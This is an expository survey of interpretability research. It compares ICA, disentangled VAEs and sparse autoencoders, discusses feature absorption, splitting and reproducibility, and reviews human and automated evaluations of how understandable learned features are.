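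Three people took a version of the word intrusion test. For each component, they saw the four words with the most extreme values in one direction and an intruder from another component. Testing both directions of every component gave 1,024 questions. On average, they found the intruder 42% of the time for ICA and 31% for the original dimensions, compared with 20% expected from guessing. All three found it for 19% of the ICA questions and 9% of the original ones.

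The gap is larger after correcting for lucky guesses. If annotators either recognized the intruder or guessed at random, they recognized it in about 27% of the ICA questions and 14% of the others. Musil and Mareček also found that a component usually has a clear meaning in only one direction, so people would have to guess on about half the questions even if every component were meaningful. Recognizing the intruder in 27% of questions, out of a possible 50% or so, suggests that a little over half of the ICA components were meaningful. However, the test used only three annotators, and seeing what four extreme words have in common doesn't require understanding the whole component.

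Removing correlations alone doesn't seem to produce the improvement. Musil and Mareček gave a similar test to the language model GPT-3.5, which found 46% of the intruders for ICA, 28% for the original dimensions and 27% for principal components, which are uncorrelated but not necessarily independent. They suspect that principal component analysis puts so much information into the first few components that most of the others are noise. They didn't test people on principal components. *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA* (2023) also scores components without human judges, by measuring how far the intruder is from the other words.

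Some ICA components also combine in intuitive ways. In vectors trained on fiction, one component was high for words about sounds and another for words about animals. Words with a high product of the two included "growl", "barking" and "purr", while combining sounds with doors gave "creak" and "thud". Musil and Mareček picked these examples by hand. They also found components that are easy to understand but that few people would have thought to look for, such as one for the surnames of famous people called David.

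### Disentangled representations

Linear mixing is a poor assumption for raw images because, for example, sliding a square across a picture doesn't add a fixed pattern to the pixels. Researchers who study disentangled representations instead train neural networks to find a code in which each coordinate follows one factor, even if the factors affect the data in complicated ways.

Most of their methods modify the variational autoencoder (VAE). Its encoder gives a mean and a spread for each coordinate, and its decoder rebuilds the input from values drawn at random from those ranges. Training a β-VAE minimizes

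reconstruction error + β · (KL₁ + … + KL_d),

where KLᵢ measures how far the distribution for coordinate i is from a standard Gaussian. An ordinary VAE has β = 1. A larger β makes it more costly to store information about the input, and the target for the whole code is a set of independent Gaussian coordinates. The hope is that the network will give each factor its own coordinate.

A later variant, the β-TCVAE, penalizes statistical dependence directly through the total correlation:

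TC = H(z₁) + … + H(z_d) − H(z₁, …, z_d).

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The total correlation is zero exactly when the coordinates are statistically independent, so minimizing it is a modern version of Barlow's aim.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that statistical independence can't identify the true factors in general. Rectangles provide a simple example. Suppose that a program draws them by choosing log width w and log height h independently from the same Gaussian distribution. Now define

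u = (w + h)/√2 and v = (w − h)/√2.

Here u describes the size of the rectangle and v its proportions. They are also independent Gaussian variables, and a program that sampled u and v would draw the same rectangles with the same frequencies. Yet changing w changes both u and v. No method can determine from the rectangles alone which program drew them.

The theorem extends this to any two or more independent, continuous factors. There are always infinitely many ways to transform them into new factors that have the same distribution but each depend on all the old ones. One way is to stretch each factor until its distribution is Gaussian, rotate the result and then undo the stretching. ICA avoids this problem because it allows only linear mixing, which rules out the stretching.

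The theorem may be less of a problem for human readers than it sounds, because mixtures such as size can also be easy to understand. But most of the infinitely many alternatives may be much less natural.

Locatello and colleagues also trained 12,600 models, using six methods, seven sets of images, six penalty strengths and 50 random starting points for each combination. The starting point and penalty strength mattered more than the method. The team found no reliable way to identify the good models without knowing the true factors. Stronger penalties made the randomly drawn codes less correlated, but for most methods the average codes, which researchers normally use as the representation, became more correlated.

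### Adding what the theorem leaves out

The theorem applies only when a method has no further information or assumptions. Locatello and colleagues acknowledged that real data may have structure that favours the true factors. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) groups the remedies into explicit supervision, implicit supervision and inductive biases (built-in preferences for some solutions over others).

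Labels are the most direct remedy. If someone labels the width of a few rectangles, a method can check whether one of its coordinates follows width. Video can provide similar information without labels. If only a rectangle's width changes between frames, a description by width and height changes in one coordinate, while a description by size and proportions changes in two. A method that favors fewer changes would therefore select width and height.

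Klindt and colleagues cite a series of later proofs that non-linear methods can recover the factors under particular conditions. Some cover networks that learn by comparing inputs, and others cover the classifiers in Reizinger's theorem. Recent proofs increasingly assume some form of sparsity. All of them are consistent with the impossibility theorem because each adds an assumption about the data.

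The theorem is also less of an obstacle to interpreting a trained network. If the network represents factors linearly, recovering them from its activations is a linear problem like the one ICA solves, though superposition makes it harder. Success then depends on whether the representation is in fact linear and whether the factors are independent enough for the method to separate them.

### Reconstructing images with sliders

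Disentanglement researchers usually score their models by comparing the learned coordinates with known factors. Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, designed a test that uses human participants instead. Each participant sees a current image and a target image, along with a slider for each coordinate of the code. Moving a slider immediately changes the current image. The participant tries to make it match the target, and can skip the question if they haven't succeeded after a set time.

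The first experiment used two artificial data sets, each with five known factors. One contained simple figures that varied in shape, size, rotation and position, and the other contained curves made by adding a straight line to a wave. Fifteen people worked with each data set, and everyone tried three models: an ordinary autoencoder, a VAE and a model whose sliders controlled the true factors. The second column for each data set gives a standard disentanglement score, which runs from 0 to 1.

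| Model | Shapes: completed | Shapes: score | Curves: completed | Curves: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary autoencoder | 15% | 0.14 | 34% | 0.21 |
| VAE | 51% | 0.40 | 63% | 0.40 |
| True factors | 75% | 1.00 | 83% | 1.00 |

People did much better with the true factors than with the autoencoder on both data sets (p < 0.0001). This is some of the most direct evidence that separate control helps people. However, participants could also succeed without understanding the sliders, by moving each one until the displayed match improved. In smaller think-aloud sessions, participants described doing this when the sliders made no sense to them.

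One participant was confused that two of the VAE's sliders moved the shape diagonally, and had to experiment to place it correctly. This resembles the ambiguity in the theorem, because positions along two diagonals describe a location as completely as horizontal and vertical positions do.

Ross and colleagues then used handwritten digits, whose true factors are unknown. They assigned fifteen people to each model. With five continuous sliders, completion rates were 38% for the autoencoder, 40% for the VAE and 62% for the β-TCVAE. The rate was 73% for a β-TCVAE that was also trained on digit labels and had a separate control for choosing the digit. With ten sliders, the rates were 35% for the autoencoder and 71% for the model trained with labels.

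The β-TCVAE results fit the idea that statistical independence helps, but the groups were small and individual scores varied widely. The clearest contrast was between the autoencoder and the model with labels, which owed part of its advantage to human supervision. Participants often gave the controls of the model with labels matching names, such as "digit" and "rotation". They disagreed more about the β-TCVAE's controls, which they gave names like "3-5-6" and "thickness". The true differences between models may be larger than those measured, because Ross and colleagues excluded people who completed no digits, which removed many more people from the hardest model's group than from the easiest's.

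In a simpler test, participants saw examples of one coordinate at low, medium and high values and judged its value in a new example. This test did not separate the models. For the curves, people scored 81% with the autoencoder and only 65% with the true factors in one version of the test. Participants mostly matched pictures by eye without working out what the coordinate did.

The curves were also hard because people could barely see a change in a wave's frequency when its amplitude was close to zero, even though the factors were statistically independent by construction. The explanation of frequency depends on amplitude, so true, independent factors can still fail to be independently additive. For this reason, Ross and colleagues argued that people should see interacting parts together. They also suggested that a code with 100 coordinates might be impossible to understand unless a person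 needed only a few at a time, which would require sparsity as well as independence.

### Correlated and nested factors

All these methods start from the premise that the factors behind the data are independent, or nearly so. In the world, they often aren't. Feathers usually come with wings, and tall people tend to weigh more. If the width and height of rectangles have equal variance but a correlation of 0.6, then size and proportions are uncorrelated, because

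Cov(w + h, w − h) = Var(w) − Var(h) = 0.

A method that penalizes correlation would prefer size and proportions even if the program that drew the rectangles used width and height.

One could reply that correlation makes factors harder to find but not harder to understand. Colour and shape are still separate ideas even when most squares are green. So the loss of statistical independence may not matter to a reader if the method has found the right features some other way.

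Nested factors are more awkward because they can't recombine freely. An ordinary SAE might represent birds and other animals with two features that are never active together, one for "bird" and one for "generic animal". Ayonrinde and colleagues propose arranging features in trees, so that "bird" can be active only if "animal" is. Each feature still adds its own vector, and a person can understand each tree separately, as a factor with several parts. The researchers expect these trees to be shallow and show that they can shorten the description of the data, but they didn't test whether people find them easier to read.

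A single tree would also misdescribe many things. In *A Critique of Pure Hierarchy*, McClelland, Sadeghi and Saxe analysed people's ratings of 50 mammals on 85 properties. The weasel resembled small mammals such as the squirrel, but it was almost as similar to the fox and other predators. A tree has to put it in one group or the other. They also cite experiments by Glick in which people judged a mammal and a bird more alike if the two animals were similar in size or ferocity. A tree that separates mammals from birds can't express this, because "predator" applies to some members of both branches.

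McClelland and colleagues therefore preferred a set of dimensions that could be nested or cut across each other. When they required each dimension to use few properties, they obtained four that people can easily name: aquatic or land, large or small, predator or prey, and primate or other mammal. Several small trees could achieve something similar, with one for kinds of animal and another for ways of feeding. But if being a predator means something different for an owl and a weasel, a reader still has to consider the trees together.

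### Factors with more than one dimension

Some factors may not fit on a single direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that language models place the days of the week in order around a circle. Knowing a point's horizontal position on a circle leaves at most two possible vertical positions, so the two are dependent, and rotating the axes doesn't change this.

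Engels and colleagues call a feature with several dimensions reducible if a rotation can split it into parts that are either statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be, or never active together, as with different breeds of dog. Otherwise, it is irreducible. They proposed that a network's activations are sums of many sparse, irreducible features, each of which may occupy a line, a plane or a larger space.

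An SAE tends to cover a circle with many overlapping features, because activating one feature close to the right point is sparser than activating two that together describe the point. Engels and colleagues used this to search for circles by grouping dictionary features with similar directions and rebuilding the activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, they found circles for days, months and the years of the twentieth century. They also changed positions on the circles in two larger models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and concluded that the models used the circles to answer questions about which day or month comes a certain time after another.

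A person reading dictionary features one by one could miss the circle. Ayonrinde and colleagues mention the group-sparse autoencoder as a solution. Few of its groups are active at once, but all the dimensions within an active group can be used together. The reader would then learn "day of the week" as a single factor with two coordinates. An object's rotation needs similar treatment because the two ends of a rotation slider look almost identical, as Ross and colleagues found.

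Later evidence complicates the weekday example. Engels and colleagues had suggested that the circle might represent time continuously, with words like "early" and "late" moving a day towards its neighbours. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. Clock times shifted each day's position by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Unrelated phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size.

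When Gupta and colleagues then moved the representation of a day up to halfway towards the next or previous day, the model's predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it equally far in a direction outside the circle changed the prediction by one to two hours. When they moved the representation around the circle in an early layer, the model's behaviour changed little near each day and quickly between days. In ordinary web text, the days formed seven clusters once they had removed shifts that affected all the days equally.

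Gupta and colleagues concluded that the circle of weekdays consists of seven separate states, so a reader might do better with seven labels than with a continuous angle. The labels would still belong together as one factor, because they are mutually exclusive and have an order. The study covered only weekdays, and colours or other continuous properties may behave differently. It also cites work from 2026 which found that correlations in the training data can produce circular arrangements, and that a model may arrange a concept in a circle without using the circle to calculate. A group of features can therefore have a striking shape that tells a reader little about how the network works.

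### Which object is blue?

Even perfectly understandable features can lose information when several objects are present, which is the binding problem again. The explanations of blue, triangle, red and square add up easily, but the total doesn't include which colour belongs to which shape. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) point out in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* that the same happens with relations, since a duck on a capybara and a capybara on a duck have the same features.

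One solution is to have a feature for each combination, such as "blue triangle". Olah notes that such a local code can represent any set of coloured shapes. But independent features were attractive because so few are needed, and this solution needs many more. To cover every combination of twenty on-off properties, it would need over a million features instead of twenty.

Networks could instead mark features according to the object they describe. Wattenberg and Viégas discuss a scheme that represents an ordered pair of objects, x and y, as

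r = Ax + By,

where A and B are different matrices. The blue triangle and red square become A(blue + triangle) + B(red + square). Exchanging the colours gives a different vector. A reader can also recover the parts, because A·blue and B·blue are separate directions.

An SAE trained on such vectors would probably learn both directions, so its dictionary would contain "blue" twice. Wattenberg and Viégas call these duplicates echo features. Two positions double the size of the dictionary and three positions triple it. A person could still read each feature alone, as "blue, first object", but would have to match it with other features for the same position to learn what is blue. To remove blue from the network's representation, they would also have to find every echo. Wattenberg and Viégas describe this as an idealized case, and it is an open question whether real networks behave this way.

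They also discuss evidence that language models may bind things by reference. In that case, a network would attach the same arbitrary tag to "blue" and "triangle", and another to "red" and "square". A dictionary might then include features for the tags. Nobody could label these features by looking at the inputs that activate them, because a single tag has no meaning and all that matters is whether two tags match.

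## Where sparsity and independence conflict

A sparsity penalty is smaller for one active feature than for two, so it encourages features for combinations, such as "blue triangle". It does this even when only one object is in view and the code doesn't need to record which color belongs to which shape. The code gets sparser, but a person may no longer be able to read its features one at a time.

### Two factors and three features

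Ayonrinde and colleagues illustrate the conflict with two on-off factors, A and B, each of which adds a fixed vector to a network's activations. Each factor is present with probability 0.1, independently of the other. A dictionary could have one feature for A and one for B, and activate both when both factors are present. Or it could have three features that are never active together, for "A only", "B only" and "both". The direction for "both" is the sum of the directions for A and B. Either dictionary rebuilds the activations perfectly.

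| Features | L0 | Bits per input |
|---|---|---|
| A; B | 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20 | 0.938 |
| A only; B only; both | 0.09 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.19 | 0.954 |

The three-feature code is sparser, but its features are dependent, because when one is on, the others are off. To tell whether A is present, a reader has to check two features. The problem grows with the number of factors. For twenty such factors, one feature per factor gives an L0 of 2. Using one feature per combination lowers L0 to 0.88 but requires 1,048,575 features.

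The last column of the table shows description length, the number of bits needed to transmit an explanation, which Ayonrinde and colleagues propose minimizing instead of L0. By Hinton and colleagues' formula for on-off units, A and B take 0.469 bits each, while the three exclusive features take 0.4365, 0.4365 and 0.0808 bits. Both codes carry the same information, so the three-feature code's extra 0.016 bits comes entirely from describing dependent features as if they were independent. This excess equals the total correlation of the three features, which the β-TCVAE penalizes.

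The result changes if A and B tend to occur together. With a correlation of 0.5, the three features take 0.837 bits, while A and B still take 0.938. The two codes take the same number of bits at a correlation of about 0.16. Ayonrinde and colleagues accept this because a common combination can be worth its own feature, much as people call thunder, wind and rain a storm.

The sixteen coloured shapes show, however, that description length does not measure readability. The bits for each unit add up to 5.4 for the local code, 6.5 for the colour-plus-shape code and 4 for the dense code. Minimizing description length would therefore select the dense code, and minimizing L0 would select the local code, but the colour-plus-shape code is the easiest to read.

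Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore also require independent additivity. This excludes the dense code if the network adds a colour pattern to a shape pattern, because four fixed directions can't rebuild all sixteen sums. The local code would still have a shorter description than the colour-plus-shape code. The colour-plus-shape code looks long only because the formula counts bits for each of the four colour units separately, although exactly one is always on. A single colour factor with four values takes 2 bits, and so does a shape factor. The total is then 4 bits, the minimum for sixteen equally likely objects.

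### Description length for a real dictionary

For a dictionary of D features, Ayonrinde and colleagues give an approximate upper limit on the description length of one input:

DL = L0 · (B + log₂ D)

Here B is the number of bits for each active value, and log₂ D is the number needed to say which feature is active. Because a smaller L0 usually comes with a larger D, the shortest description lies somewhere between a dense code and an extremely sparse one. At the sparse extreme, called one-hot, every possible text has its own dictionary entry and only one entry is ever active. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and the example uses texts of 128 tokens, so D is 50,257¹²⁸. With B = 7, the figures are:

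| Code | Calculation | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 dictionary | 65 × (7 + log₂ 25,000) | 1,405 |
| One-hot | 1 × (7 + 128 × log₂ 50,257) | 2,006 |
| Raw activations | 7 × 768 | 5,376 |

The paper gives 13,993 bits for the one-hot code, which comes from multiplying 7 by log₂ D, but its formula adds them. After the correction, the dictionary still has the shortest description, but the one-hot code's description is now shorter than that of the raw activations rather than longer.

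The comparison also favors the dictionary because it doesn't count the 7% of the variation in the activations that the dictionary loses and the other two codes keep. But the formula leaves out the bits needed to transmit the dictionary itself. For GPT-2 that is about 134 million bits, or 1.3 bits per token when spread over 100 million tokens. A one-hot dictionary would have about 10⁶⁰¹ entries, which is too many to transmit.

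Ayonrinde and colleagues tried their method on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They trained SAEs with different dictionary sizes and L0 values, kept those with the same reconstruction error, and calculated how many bits each code took. Small dictionaries with many active features learned dots and short fragments. Very large, sparse dictionaries learned shapes close to whole digits from the training data. A dictionary in between gave the shortest description, and its features looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. Strokes are a sensible way to describe handwriting, but this judgment comes from looking at a sample of features, not from a test with readers.

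The method is also hard to apply to language models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) object in *Sparse but Wrong* that it can't select L0 for a dictionary of a given size, because it only compares SAEs with nearly equal reconstruction error, and changing L0 alone changes that error.

### Feature splitting

When researchers train larger dictionaries on language models, they often find that one feature splits into several narrower ones, which they call feature splitting. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) cite a feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as text. In a larger dictionary, it became three features, one each for letters, digits and encoded text.

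Some feature splits are useful. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found one feature for words beginning with a capital L and another for words beginning with a small l. Both are easy to identify, and some readers will want the distinction. Other splits add labels without adding information, such as the dozens of features for the letter P in different contexts that Ayonrinde and colleagues mention.

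Larger dictionaries can also merge features. For example, nine features for coloured shapes can replace three for colour and three for shape. Leask and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2, where some features of a larger dictionary each resembled several features of a smaller one.

### Feature absorption

Chanin and colleagues identified a less visible fault, feature absorption, which arises when one factor implies another. For example, the word "short" starts with S, so a correct code would activate both the "short" feature and the general "starts with S" feature. An SAE can use one fewer activation by adding the "starts with S" direction to its "short" feature and leaving the general feature off. The reconstruction is unchanged, but the general feature now means "starts with S, unless the word is *short*".

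They reproduced this with four artificial features at right angles. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered them perfectly. Then they made feature 1, present in 5% of inputs, occur only when feature 0, present in 25%, was also there. The SAE learned to switch off feature 0 whenever feature 1 was present, and the direction it learned for feature 1 became the sum of the two features' directions.

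The two features have a combined L0 of 0.30 when used correctly, and absorption lowers it to 0.25. Minimizing description length would still favor absorption, which reduces it from 1.098 to 1.008 bits. To do better, a code must transmit feature 1 only when feature 0 is on, as in the trees proposed for "animal" and "bird", which brings the description length to 0.992 bits.

In Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, Chanin and colleagues found a feature that seemed to track words starting with S. It did not activate on "short", but a feature for that specific word did. The "starts with S" component of the "short" feature's direction was about a fifth as large as the general feature's, but the "short" feature was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount. Switching off the "short" feature made the model worse at giving the word's first letter. When the researchers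 first removed the "starts with S" component from the feature's direction, switching the feature off had little effect. The model was therefore getting the letter from the "starts with S" component that the "short" feature had absorbed.

To measure how common absorption is, they trained a probe, a simple classifier, to recognize first letters from the activations. They then counted the words where the probe was correct but the first-letter features stayed off and a more specific feature supplied the letter. Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was more frequent in larger and sparser SAEs. Their count is probably too low, because it leaves out cases where several features share the absorbed direction or the general feature is only weakly active. It also covers only spelling, so the rate for other concepts could differ.

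Absorption undermines the reason for wanting independent features. If "starts with S" is off, a reader can't conclude that the word starts with another letter without checking all the specific features that might have absorbed it. The reader also won't find the problem by looking at the general feature's strongest examples, because the feature is off in the exceptions.

### Choosing the number of active features

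SAE researchers have usually treated the trade-off between L0 and reconstruction error as a free choice. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that an SAE learns the wrong features if its L0 is too far from the number of factors present.

Suppose that an input is equally likely to contain only factor A, only factor B, or both. Both factors have strength 1 and their directions are at right angles, but the code can use only one feature per input. If the features match the factors' directions, the code omits one factor whenever both are present, and the average squared error is 0.33. Tilting B's feature about 32 degrees towards A reduces the error to 0.13, because that feature then recovers most of both factors at once, but it no longer represents B alone.

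Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the same effect with 50 artificial features, of which 11 were active on average. They trained SAEs with three values of L0:

- With L0 set to 11, the SAE learned the true features.
- With L0 set to 18, it learned many of them correctly but mixed others.
- With L0 set to 5, every feature was a mixture.

At an L0 of 5, the faulty dictionary had a squared error of 2.73, while the true one had 4.88. A researcher choosing between them by reconstruction error would have picked the faulty one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also proved that when L0 is too low, training moves away from the true features even if it starts from them.

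The mixing depends on how the factors are correlated. Each feature includes a little of the factors that tend to occur with it and a negative amount of those that tend to be absent when it is present. A feature for French poetry, for example, might contain a small negative amount of Harry Potter. In these experiments, the SAE recovered correlated features when L0, the number of features active at once, was right, so the mixing came from combining correlated factors with too low an L0.

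Whether L0 falls or rises during training also matters. The SAE recovered the true features when L0 fell from 20 to 11, but many features remained wrong when it rose from 2 to 11.

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest looking at the average similarity between pairs of directions in the dictionary, since mixtures of the same factors resemble each other. In the artificial data, this average was lowest at the true L0. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Classifiers that predicted labelled properties from a few features also worked best at an L0 of around 200. It is encouraging that the two measures agree, but the similarity curve was nearly flat over a wide range for one layer of Gemma, so average similarity is better for ruling out very low L0 values than for finding the best one.

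There may not be a single best L0. At an L0 of 750, some features seemed to become cleaner while others became more mixed, which suggests that features need different thresholds. The JumpReLU SAE, a newer design, lets each feature have its own threshold, and its L0 stayed close to 11 on the artificial data over a wide range of penalties.

An L0 of 200 exceeds what a person can keep in mind by even more than the GPT-2 dictionary's 65. On this evidence, lowering L0 to shorten explanations would make each feature less clear. Training at the higher L0 and showing only the top-ranked features would leave the explanation incomplete, but wouldn't distort the features it includes.

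### Different dictionaries for the same network

Klindt and colleagues hoped that a method reaching the highest interpretability would have recovered the true features. If SAEs did this reliably, two SAEs trained on the same network should recover the same features. Leask and colleagues tested this with eight SAEs of different sizes, from 768 to 98,304 features, all trained on one layer of GPT-2. They inserted features from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measured the change in reconstruction error.

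Adding features that resembled nothing in the smaller dictionary tended to reduce the error, so the smaller dictionary had been missing information. The 1,536-feature dictionary had 657 such features, including one for "make sure". Adding features that resembled existing ones tended to increase the error, because the combined dictionary then represented the same thing twice.

Leask and colleagues also tested whether features can be broken down further. They trained a second SAE on the directions of the 49,152 features in a dictionary. It described each direction using about four features from a new dictionary of 2,304. The feature for Albert Einstein broke down into features that included scientists, famous people, German, and words starting with E. Given descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the matching original feature from five options 73% of the time. But the second SAE explained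 only 55% of the variation in the directions, so the parts leave out much of the original features.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained dictionaries of the same size on the same data in the same order, changing only the random numbers from which training started. They paired the features of two dictionaries to make the pairs as similar as possible, and counted a feature as shared if its encoder weights and its dictionary direction both matched those of the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

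By this standard, two SAEs with about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared 30% of their features. Two SAEs with about 33,000 features for a much smaller model, Pythia 160M, shared 42%. Even among nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE appeared in none of the other eight. These unmatched features were harder to explain on average, but many had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

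How much the SAEs disagree depends on the method. SAEs trained with an L1 penalty agreed more than those that keep a fixed number of features active. Earlier studies of smaller L1-trained dictionaries for GPT-2 found over 90% agreement. Agreement increased with longer training and decreased with larger dictionaries.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the features that reappear across training runs contribute most to reconstructing the activations and preserving the model's predictions. The features that don't reappear have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare details of wording, but together they occupy much the same region of the activation space in every run. Training seems to recover this region reliably but produce different directions within it, a problem like the one that Gaussian sources pose for ICA.

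These results show that one SAE's dictionary can't be treated as the complete list of a network's features, but a correct list may still exist. The artificial examples had one by construction, and SAEs missed it because absorption or mixing scored better. An SAE's training can also stop at many solutions, so two runs may disagree even when one is closer to the truth.

These findings weaken the argument that a dictionary's features are the model's true ones because people can interpret them. Two dictionaries can share fewer than half their features even when both are full of features that people find meaningful. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE divides the activations in a useful way rather than listing the features the model "truly" uses. Leask and colleagues advise choosing the dictionary size to suit the task. Someone who wants to know whether a model distinguishes chemical elements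 needs a finer division than someone who wants to know whether a text is about chemistry.

### Remedies

Matryoshka SAEs train several nested dictionaries of increasing size. Each dictionary includes the smaller ones and has to reconstruct the activations by itself. A general feature in the smallest dictionary therefore has to cover "short" itself, because the more specific feature isn't available there. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) showed the benefit with artificial features arranged as parents and children. An ordinary SAE switched off the parent when a child was present, while the Matryoshka SAE avoided this.

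*C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead adds a penalty based on how the SAE uses each feature across many inputs. Each feature's score is the square root of the sum of its squared activations. A feature that is active at strength 1 for 100 inputs scores 10. If two features divide those inputs equally, each scores about 7.1, for a total of 14.1, although L0 and L1 don't change. Penalizing the total therefore discourages splitting. The penalty applies only to features with similar directions, so that unrelated features don't merge.

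The comparison used Gemma-2-2B and dictionaries of 65,536 features with 100 active. It also included OrtSAE, which pushes similar directions apart. The table gives averages over five runs. Fidelity measures how well the model preserves its output when the reconstruction replaces its activations. The explanation score measures how well one language model predicts a feature's activity from a description written by another model.

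| Method | Absorption rate | Features per letter | Fidelity | Explanation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (Batch TopK) | 0.191 | 1.10 | 0.962 | 0.931 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 | 1.06 | 0.962 | 0.930 |
| C²R | 0.066 | 1.04 | 0.963 | 0.931 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 | 1.07 | 0.960 | 0.931 |

C²R reduced absorption by about two thirds, and Matryoshka training reduced it by about four fifths. Matryoshka has the lowest absorption in Jin and colleagues' table, although they write that C²R consistently achieved the best absorption in this comparison. They favour C²R because Matryoshka training lowers fidelity, though here the difference is only 0.003. C²R had the lowest absorption on Qwen3-8B, and Matryoshka had the lowest on Llama-3-8B. The splitting figures are too close to show that any method is better, given the variation between runs.

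The explanation scores hardly differ, even though the standard SAE absorbed letters about five times as often as the Matryoshka one. Such a score can evidently stay high while a feature has many exceptions that its description doesn't mention. Researchers relying on it alone would have had no reason to prefer the repaired dictionaries.

Neither method settles which features are right. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that nesting doesn't guarantee the same features in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues addressed this by pooling the distinct features from several runs, which produced more stable SAEs that explained as much of the variation as before. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that if two different factors happen to have similar directions, C²R's penalty may suppress a distinction that the network really makes.

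## Experiments on whether people understand sparse representations better

Experiments with people test more directly than automated explanation scores whether a dictionary helps a human reader. Most compare a network's own units with the features of a learned dictionary, and people usually do better with the dictionary. But switching to a dictionary changes several things besides sparsity, and most participants only had to judge whether a feature's examples had something in common.

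### Word vectors

Early comparisons used word vectors and the word intrusion task, in which people look for the word that doesn't belong. In 2012, Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell reported that people found the intruder 46.33% of the time with dense vectors and 92.33% of the time with sparse, non-negative ones. In 2015, Faruqui and colleagues converted existing dense vectors into longer, sparse ones, and people's success rate rose from 57% to 71%.

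A random guess among six words finds the intruder about 17% of the time. If people guessed whenever they didn't recognize the intruder, they recognized it in 36% of Murphy and colleagues' dense sets and 91% of their sparse ones, and in 48% of Faruqui and colleagues' dense sets and 65% of their sparse ones.

The 2015 result is better evidence of sparsity's effect, because both codes came from the same vectors. Murphy and colleagues also removed negative values, which may help by itself, since Musil and Mareček's components usually had a clear meaning in only one direction.

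Even in Faruqui and colleagues' experiment, the sparse vectors were also longer than the dense ones. With more dimensions, each can cover a narrower group of words, which people may recognize more easily regardless of how many dimensions are active for each word. Musil and Mareček raised word intrusion scores with ICA, which has no sparsity penalty. Corrected for guessing, their gain was about 13 percentage points, compared with 17 for Faruqui and colleagues. The experiments used different vectors, so they can't show which method is better, but they do show that methods other than sparse coding can raise intrusion scores.

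### Ratings of language-model features

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) compared the neurons of a language model with the features of an SAE. According to *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024), one of the 2023 paper's authors rated 162 neurons and features, using examples from across each one's range of activations, and found the features substantially more interpretable. Including weaker activations was a strength, because a feature's strongest examples can have something in common even if the rest don't. But with only one rater, the study couldn't measure how much ratings vary between people, and that rater had helped to develop the method.

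Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used several raters. They trained SAEs on Pythia-70M, a very small public language model, with 64 times as many features as the vectors had dimensions. For each neuron or feature, a rater saw:

- the tokens that activated it most strongly
- the tokens whose predicted probability changed most when the researchers switched it off
- passages of text, with darker shading where it was more active

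The rater then wrote a description of the neuron or feature and scored its interpretability from 0 to 100. Some neurons and features came from a random sample. Others were the 30 with the largest estimated effect on one of two tasks: choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, or identifying people's professions from their biographies.

| Sample | Neurons | Sparse features |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 32.6 | 52.8 |
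| Largest effect on verb agreement | 30.2 | 62.3 |
| Largest effect on profession | 36.0 | 81.5 |

The random sample gives the fairest estimate of the difference between a typical neuron and a typical feature, which is 20 points. In that sample, a typical feature scored only slightly above the middle of the scale. The 81.5 figure is for features chosen for their effect on a task about jobs, where many features concern everyday things such as nursing or women's names. Choosing neurons by effect made little difference to their scores. The features that matter most for a decision may be easier to read than average, which would help anyone trying to explain that decision.

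The raters, called crowdworkers in the paper, were members of an online group for machine-learning researchers interested in AI safety. Marks and colleagues don't say how many took part, and they acknowledge that a random sample of people would probably disagree more. Their "neurons" also included coordinates of vectors that had not just passed through a non-linear function such as ReLU. There is less reason to expect one of these coordinates to have a meaning of its own, so the neurons may have been an easy baseline to beat.

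A rating measures how well people think they understand a feature. Marks and colleagues noticed that raters often described the topic of the examples, such as politics, and overlooked their grammar, such as a pattern of plural nouns. A rater who made this mistake could give a high score to a feature they had misunderstood. This matters most for the verb-agreement features, because that task depends on grammar.

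### How well automated judges agree with people

Having people rate thousands of features is too expensive for most researchers, so they usually rely on explanation scores. One language model describes a feature, and the score measures how well another model predicts the feature's activity from that description.

Jin and colleagues checked this procedure against three people recruited at a university, who had high-school-level English. Each person studied 30 features, wrote a description of each, and predicted whether it would be active in each of 15 new texts. Their predictions matched those of the automated judge, GPT-5-mini, 97.3% of the time. But their scores for the features agreed less closely with the model's, with a correlation that averaged 0.74 and ranged from 0.63 to 0.86 across the three people.

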